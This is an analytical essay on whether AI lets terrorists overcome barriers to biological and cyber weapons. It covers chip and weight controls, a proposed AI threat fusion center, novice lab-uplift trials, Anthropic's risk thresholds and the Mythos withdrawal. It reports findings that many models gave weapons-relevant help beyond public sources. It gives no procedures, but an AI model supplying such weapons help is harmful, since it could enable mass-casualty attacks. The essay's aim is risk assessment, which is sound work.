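They also want governments to test these safeguards and the law to presume a developer partly responsible if someone uses its model to cause great harm. They accept that each measure will sometimes fail and hope that several together will stop most attempts. For the same reason, they aim to protect model weights from well-funded terrorists and disloyal employees, but not from a superpower's best spies. Full protection could take years and might drive out the many Chinese researchers American AI companies depend on.

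### Are chips like uranium?

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium". Both are physical goods that are very hard to make and that inspectors can count, unlike ideas. More chips also lead to more capable AI. The paper cites a correlation of over 95% between the computing power that goes into a model and its scores on standard tests.

Three months earlier, Schmidt had put his name to a more skeptical report by Zelikow and colleagues. It called it "premature and unwise" to rely on atomic energy analogies that divide countries into haves and have-nots. Private companies control AI, whereas governments built the bomb, and the leading countries had not yet settled their own AI policies. The report also described the experience with universal agreements as discouraging for biological and chemical weapons and mixed for nuclear weapons. The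 United States and the Soviet Union took 18 years to reach their first nuclear agreement, and only after the worst of their confrontation had passed.

But Zelikow and colleagues thought a smaller group of supplier countries might be able to control chips. The United States, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Israel dominate the supply of AI hardware outside China. They suggested that China could join such a group while staying outside the inner circle of allies that studied the most dangerous capabilities. Their doubts therefore count more against a universal treaty than against tracking chips.

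Open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to run or alter, are a more serious problem for the comparison. Every nuclear bomb needs its own uranium or plutonium, whereas a model needs an enormous number of chips only for its training. After that, people can copy it at almost no cost and run each copy on far fewer chips. Controls on chips can limit who builds the most powerful models, including rival states and pariah states, but they do much less to stop a terrorist from using a model that somebody else has already published.

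Hendrycks and colleagues write that publishing a model capable of helping to make WMD may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing one, because nobody can take back a published model. They propose an international ban on publishing models with the skills of an expert virologist. China would have to take part. Zelikow and colleagues observed in 2024 that the best open-weight model might already be Chinese. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, and they are only months behind the strongest American models.

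Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would cooperate out of self-interest, since terrorists armed with AI would threaten it too. They point out that the United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons despite their hostility. That is plausible, but those agreements mostly covered dangerous materials and weapons. With AI, Beijing would have to stop its companies from giving away a product that helps them compete.

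Zelikow and colleagues expected restrictions on weights to "mitigate proliferation, not prevent it". They thought governments and criminal networks would probably get some of the capabilities they wanted, which would make it even more important to develop defenses. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly say that nonproliferation is not a permanent solution but "gives time" to strengthen infrastructure, stockpile protective equipment and take other precautions.

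This is a good answer to the objection that controls will eventually fail. If the best closed models stay some months ahead of the open ones, defenders can use each new model to look for weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. A few months may be enough to fix software, although power and water systems often run for years without updates. The lead is much less useful if the defense is a new vaccine that a company must test, manufacture and distribute. Governments also have to use the time well, and Zelikow and colleagues judged that the United States was still poorly prepared for biological dangers after the COVID-19 pandemic.

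### The two arguments side by side

| Premise | Carter and colleagues, 1998 | Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might attack | Non-state groups, some with state backing | Terrorist groups and small pariah states |
| Why they would | A wider range of motives than before | Little discussion of motives |
| How they get the means | Loose Russian weapons, smuggling networks, easier technology | AI supplies the expertise |
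| Why society is vulnerable | Fragile networks for energy and information | Fragile infrastructure, slow software repairs and slow cures |
| What is wrong with the defense | Law enforcement and national security work apart | Threats cannot reliably deter rogue actors |
| Main remedy | Shared intelligence and advance planning | Control of chips, weights and access to models |

Hendrycks and colleagues are more specific than the 1998 article about how small groups would become so dangerous. They focus on the skill needed to make a weapon, which the 1998 article barely discussed. This makes their claim easier to test. One way they suggest tracking the risk is to test whether amateurs in a controlled setting could create powerful biological or cyber weapons.

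Carter, Deutch and Zelikow at least argued that terrorists' motives were changing, and that premise has held up fairly well. Hendrycks and colleagues say less about who would want to carry out an attack, and mostly assume that some groups will try. Their assumption may be reasonable if AI makes an attack easy enough for one person to carry out alone, because a very small "apocalyptic residual" would then be enough. If an attack still takes money, a laboratory and a team that can keep a secret, the risk depends heavily on how many groups have both the desire and the discipline.

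The 1998 article's strongest point, about a divided government, has only a minor counterpart in the 2025 paper. Hendrycks and colleagues want security agencies to tell AI companies more about hackers and other threats.

### A counterterrorism center for AI

Rebecca Hersman, who once ran the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, writes mainly about the division of knowledge between government and AI companies. She wrote *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) in July, soon after the American government forced the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos model temporarily. She argued that government and industry had been improvising because they lacked a shared set of facts. AI companies can see suspicious requests to their models but don't know which match a real plot, while intelligence agencies know more about who is seeking weapons but can't see what those people ask a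 model. Much of what the agencies know is classified, and few company employees have clearance to read it.

Hersman proposed an AI Threat Fusion Center, where staff with security clearances from both sides would work together. They would exchange threat information every day, test advanced models using classified knowledge, and pass on warnings in a crisis. She wanted the center to begin with biology, because companies and agencies already have ways to share information about cyberattacks but nothing comparable for biological threats. She modeled it on the National Counterterrorism Center, which has secure facilities and legal rules for protecting information about Americans. She does not mention the similar center proposed in the 1998 article.

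In some ways, the new center would have a harder task than the National Counterterrorism Center, which brings together agencies that all answer to the president. AI companies compete with one another and have reason to fear regulators. A company that shares a dangerous finding may even risk prosecution under export control law, so Hersman observes that saying nothing can be safer. She wants to give companies legal protection when they share information in good faith, and a say in running the center. Companies would share suspicious patterns and dangerous exchanges, but not records that identify users.

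Hersman also wants to bar the use of shared information to punish companies or enforce the law, and to keep the center separate from domestic policing. Companies might not cooperate otherwise. But if a company's records suggested that a customer was planning a biological attack, somebody would have to identify the customer and tell the police. Without a clear procedure for such cases, the center could recreate the separation between intelligence and law enforcement that Carter, Deutch and Zelikow criticized. The center would also learn little from companies about people who run open-weight models on their own computers, because no company would see their requests.

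## Does AI remove the barriers that stopped earlier terrorists?

Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State all wanted weapons of mass destruction, and none of them made one that killed on the scale of war. If they failed for lack of skill, an AI system that supplies that skill could remove the barrier. Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning how much more a person can do with an AI system than with other available resources, such as a search engine. So far they have found large uplift in biology work on a computer, but little or none in the one big laboratory trial. Nobody seems to have measured laboratory uplift for people with scientific training, who may be the more dangerous users.

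### Why help with one step may not matter much

An attack with such a weapon takes several steps, and failing at any of them usually ends the attempt. Suppose, for illustration, that there are five independent steps, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance of completing all five is 0.3^5, or about 0.24%.

| Where AI helps | Overall chance of success | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.24% | None |
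| One step, from 30% to 90% | 0.73% | 3 times |
| Four steps, from 30% to 60% | 3.9% | 16 times |
| All five steps, from 30% to 60% | 7.8% | 32 times |

A chatbot that gives fairly good advice at every step may therefore matter more than one that answers a single hard question brilliantly. Even with that help, most attempts would fail. But if ten groups tried, the chance that at least one would succeed would rise from about 2% to 55%.

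In a real plot, AI may not help with some steps, such as keeping the plot secret. If one of those steps has a 1% chance of success, the overall chance can't exceed 1%, however easy the other steps become. The steps are also unlikely to be independent, because a competent team tends to do well at all of them, so the gains multiply less than the table suggests.

### The trial with 153 novices

The best evidence on physical laboratory work comes from a randomized trial. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) studied 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on their own in a fully equipped laboratory, attempting five tasks that together imitate producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet. The rest could also use the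 leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' usual safety filters. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) finished all three tasks that formed the core of the work. A difference that small could easily be due to chance.

AI may still have helped, because so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. At 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. In growing cells, the core task that most people managed, 69% of those with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. That difference just missed the usual standard for statistical significance.

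In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.7, which would mean AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.6. If AI improved the chance of success at each of five independent steps by a factor of 1.4, the overall chance would rise more than fivefold. But the estimate for finishing all three core tasks was only 1.3, so the gains did not multiply across tasks, perhaps because the same capable people tended to succeed at all of them.

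Specialists and practiced forecasters had expected a bigger effect, predicting that 27% of participants would finish the core tasks with AI and 12% without it. One of the trial's authors, writing for METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, reported that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The forecasters had also expected the risk of an outbreak to rise less than laboratory skill. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that they thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift.

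The trial was easier than a real plot in that participants did not have to find materials, set up a laboratory, hide what they were doing, or join the separate tasks into one project. But they used models from mid-2025, which are now well behind the best.

### Better on a computer than at the bench

Novices gain much more from AI when the work is on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave people eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. The AI models often did better alone than with a novice, so the novices were not using the models' full abilities.

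AI models also do well on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of specialized questions about laboratory problems. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reports that the leading model in the original study got 43.8% right, while virologists answering within their own specialties got 22.1%. According to METR, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of experts on questions of this kind in early 2025.

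Chan and colleagues describe two earlier studies of how well people could plan an attack, an OpenAI study of 100 people using GPT-4 and an exercise by the RAND Corporation. Neither found a significant advantage over using the internet alone. Chan and colleagues caution against comparing such studies directly, because written questions, computer work and laboratory work require different abilities. But the three kinds of evidence fit fairly well with the idea that an attack is a chain of steps. AI has become very good at some of these steps, but an attack still depends on the others.

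### Tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and struggle to put into writing, is the usual explanation for the gap between results on the computer and in the laboratory. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. They may have learned more from watching someone do the work than from reading advice about it.

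But lack of practical skill was only part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations with AI and their laboratory notebooks, and found that the models had often given wrong advice. On one core task, the original analysis counted 56 people with AI as having asked for the right materials, but only 29 of them had followed a plan that could have worked. Twelve succeeded, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41%, rather than the 21% that made lack of practical skill look like the main obstacle.

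The people who chose a workable plan may also have been better with their hands, so the others might not have done as well even with good advice. Still, developers can correct wrong advice much more easily than they can give somebody practice. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with the newer models, and until somebody does, the null result is weak evidence of what a novice could do today.

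Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object to treating tacit knowledge as a single barrier. They estimate that people can learn to handle basic equipment in days or weeks, and point out that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022. Learning to work out why an experiment failed when no manual describes the problem takes years. In their view, the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills.

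Aum Shinrikyo doesn't fit this view well, since its scientists presumably had the basic skills and still failed. Students also have teachers, legal supplies and no reason to work in secret. Jia and colleagues could answer that Aum lacked expert judgment, which they accept as a real barrier. But that is not very reassuring, because AI models already beat virologists at solving unfamiliar problems on written tests.

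### Where Anthropic draws the line

Anthropic uses two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. The lower, CB-1, concerns help with existing weapons, and the higher, CB-2, concerns novel weapons. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 in the system card, or safety report, that accompanied the model. In November, it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2.

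The lower threshold, CB-1, matters more for most terrorists, because they have never needed a novel weapon. The anthrax letters of 2001, for example, used a well-known disease. But Anthropic's decision to treat a model as having reached CB-1 is a decision about precautions, and it doesn't show that a novice could use the model to make a weapon.

To test Mythos 5.2 against the higher threshold, Anthropic had teams work with it on difficult scientific problems for up to 16 hours. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to produce the same work without it, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed that the model fell short of the threshold but was not convinced that such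 tests would give warning before a model reaches it.

In an outside review of the same decision about the earlier Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR observed that Anthropic's case rested mostly on the model's weak judgment and ideas in tests with human participants. If a later model overcomes that weakness, most of the case will no longer hold. Anthropic had already said its June decision about Mythos 5 was much less clear than its decisions about earlier models, and thought that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

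People with training may gain more from AI than novices. Chan and colleagues reason that trained people can ask more precise questions and better judge the answers. Anthropic has already blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development," according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* (2026). Trials of novices cannot measure how much AI helps people with such training. METR calls for studies of expert teams but expects them to be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define.

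### Cyberattacks and the Mythos episode

Almost every step of a cyberattack takes place on a computer, so AI could help with most of the attack. For this reason, Anthropic gave its first Mythos model only to partners who would use it for defense. On June 9, 2026, it released a successor in two versions (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was open to the public, but a weaker model answered questions on some sensitive topics instead. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies, in collaboration with the American government.

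On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argued that the government now in effect licenses advanced models, although it has disclaimed any licensing requirement. Anthropic still sets different access rules for the two versions. According to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, while organizations must apply to use Mythos for cybersecurity or biomedical research.

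The withdrawal showed that a government can take a closed model off the market within days. But Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to defenders so they could find and fix weaknesses, and those defenders presumably lost time too.

Whether AI helps attackers more than defenders depends a lot on how quickly defenders can fix the weaknesses they find. An attacker may need only one weakness, and a defender who finds it first still has to write a fix, test it and persuade every operator to install it, sometimes on equipment that has to keep running. Power and water systems are slow to update, so AI probably favors attackers there for now.

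Defenders may do better with new software. They can use formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program cannot fail in certain specified ways. This used to take so much expert work that few people attempted it; the proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. Such a proof covers only the specified properties, and it does not protect a water plant whose operator still runs the old software. But operators who adopt verified software remove whole classes of weakness, which they cannot do by repairing one flaw at a time.

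Terrorists have not yet shown that they can exploit any advantage AI gives attackers. The British security scholars Andrew Glazzard, David McIlhatton and Paul Martin wrote in May 2026 that nobody had confidently attributed a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organization. They thought AI-assisted attacks by hostile states and organized criminals were potentially a much greater danger.

### What extremists do with AI

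Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University has some of the most direct evidence of how terrorists use AI. For a study published in July 2026, she interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a militant group in Nigeria. According to Bergen's summary, the group had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, and members of the Islamic State had trained the group in person. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction.

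Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian give other examples in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief from the Washington think tank CSIS. The Islamic State's Khorasan branch has used AI to make fake news broadcasts and has reportedly given its propagandists AI courses since 2023. Indian investigators reportedly allege that a man accused of a November 2025 bombing in Delhi used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn about explosives.

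The nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. It judged that 15 gave information beyond what was publicly available, and that a third gave real help toward a mass-casualty attack. The result is worrying for the companies' safeguards, but the study measured only the models' answers. The novices in the laboratory trial also had plenty of answers, and this study did not test whether people could act on them.

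### Is the old record still a guide?

Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin think scholars have often overstated the danger. They argue that terrorists choose tools that are cheap, reliable and easy to get, and adopt new ways of communicating more quickly than new ways of attacking. They accept that AI makes propaganda and research on targets more efficient, but find little evidence that it gives terrorists new abilities. In their view, attention to imagined catastrophes also takes money and time from other counterterrorism work, and they cite the Iraq war as a warning of what such fears can lead to.

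Byman and Subrahmanian largely agree. Guns and several types of bombs accounted for more than 80% of terrorist attacks in the past decade, and a group that experiments with something else risks failure and discovery. They expect AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", modestly improving the competence of less skilled attackers.

Bergen accepts that history but doubts that it is still a good guide. He points out that terrorists are often educated enough to use new technology. In a study he co-wrote of 79 people behind five major jihadist attacks, more than half had attended university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject. But educated terrorists are not new, so their education alone cannot make the future different. Bergen's argument is stronger if AI gives people with some scientific training the specialized knowledge they lack, but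 nobody has tested this in a laboratory.

He also cites the August 2026 announcement that Stanford scientists had used AI to design 16 new viruses. These viruses infect bacteria, not people. *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (eukaryote, 2026) disputes that they are new, comparing the model to one that has learned a famous poem and produces a reworded version. Chan and colleagues report that no published study has yet shown AI designing a new human pathogen that works in the laboratory, though they think the barriers between design and production are falling.

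Bergen takes the danger more seriously because the warnings now come from AI executives rather than politicians. This is weak evidence. The executives know their models well, but they may also benefit when people believe those models are powerful. The alarm of the 1990s didn't come only from politicians either, since scientists helped persuade Clinton.

The sceptics have the stronger argument about most terrorist groups, which have easier ways to kill and supporters they do not want to infect. But groups chose other weapons when biological ones were very hard to make, and some might choose differently if that changed. Byman and Subrahmanian themselves worry more about cults and nihilistic individuals who want mass death for its own sake. Cults may have money and scientists, as Aum did, but an individual acting alone usually has neither and would need AI to help with nearly every step.
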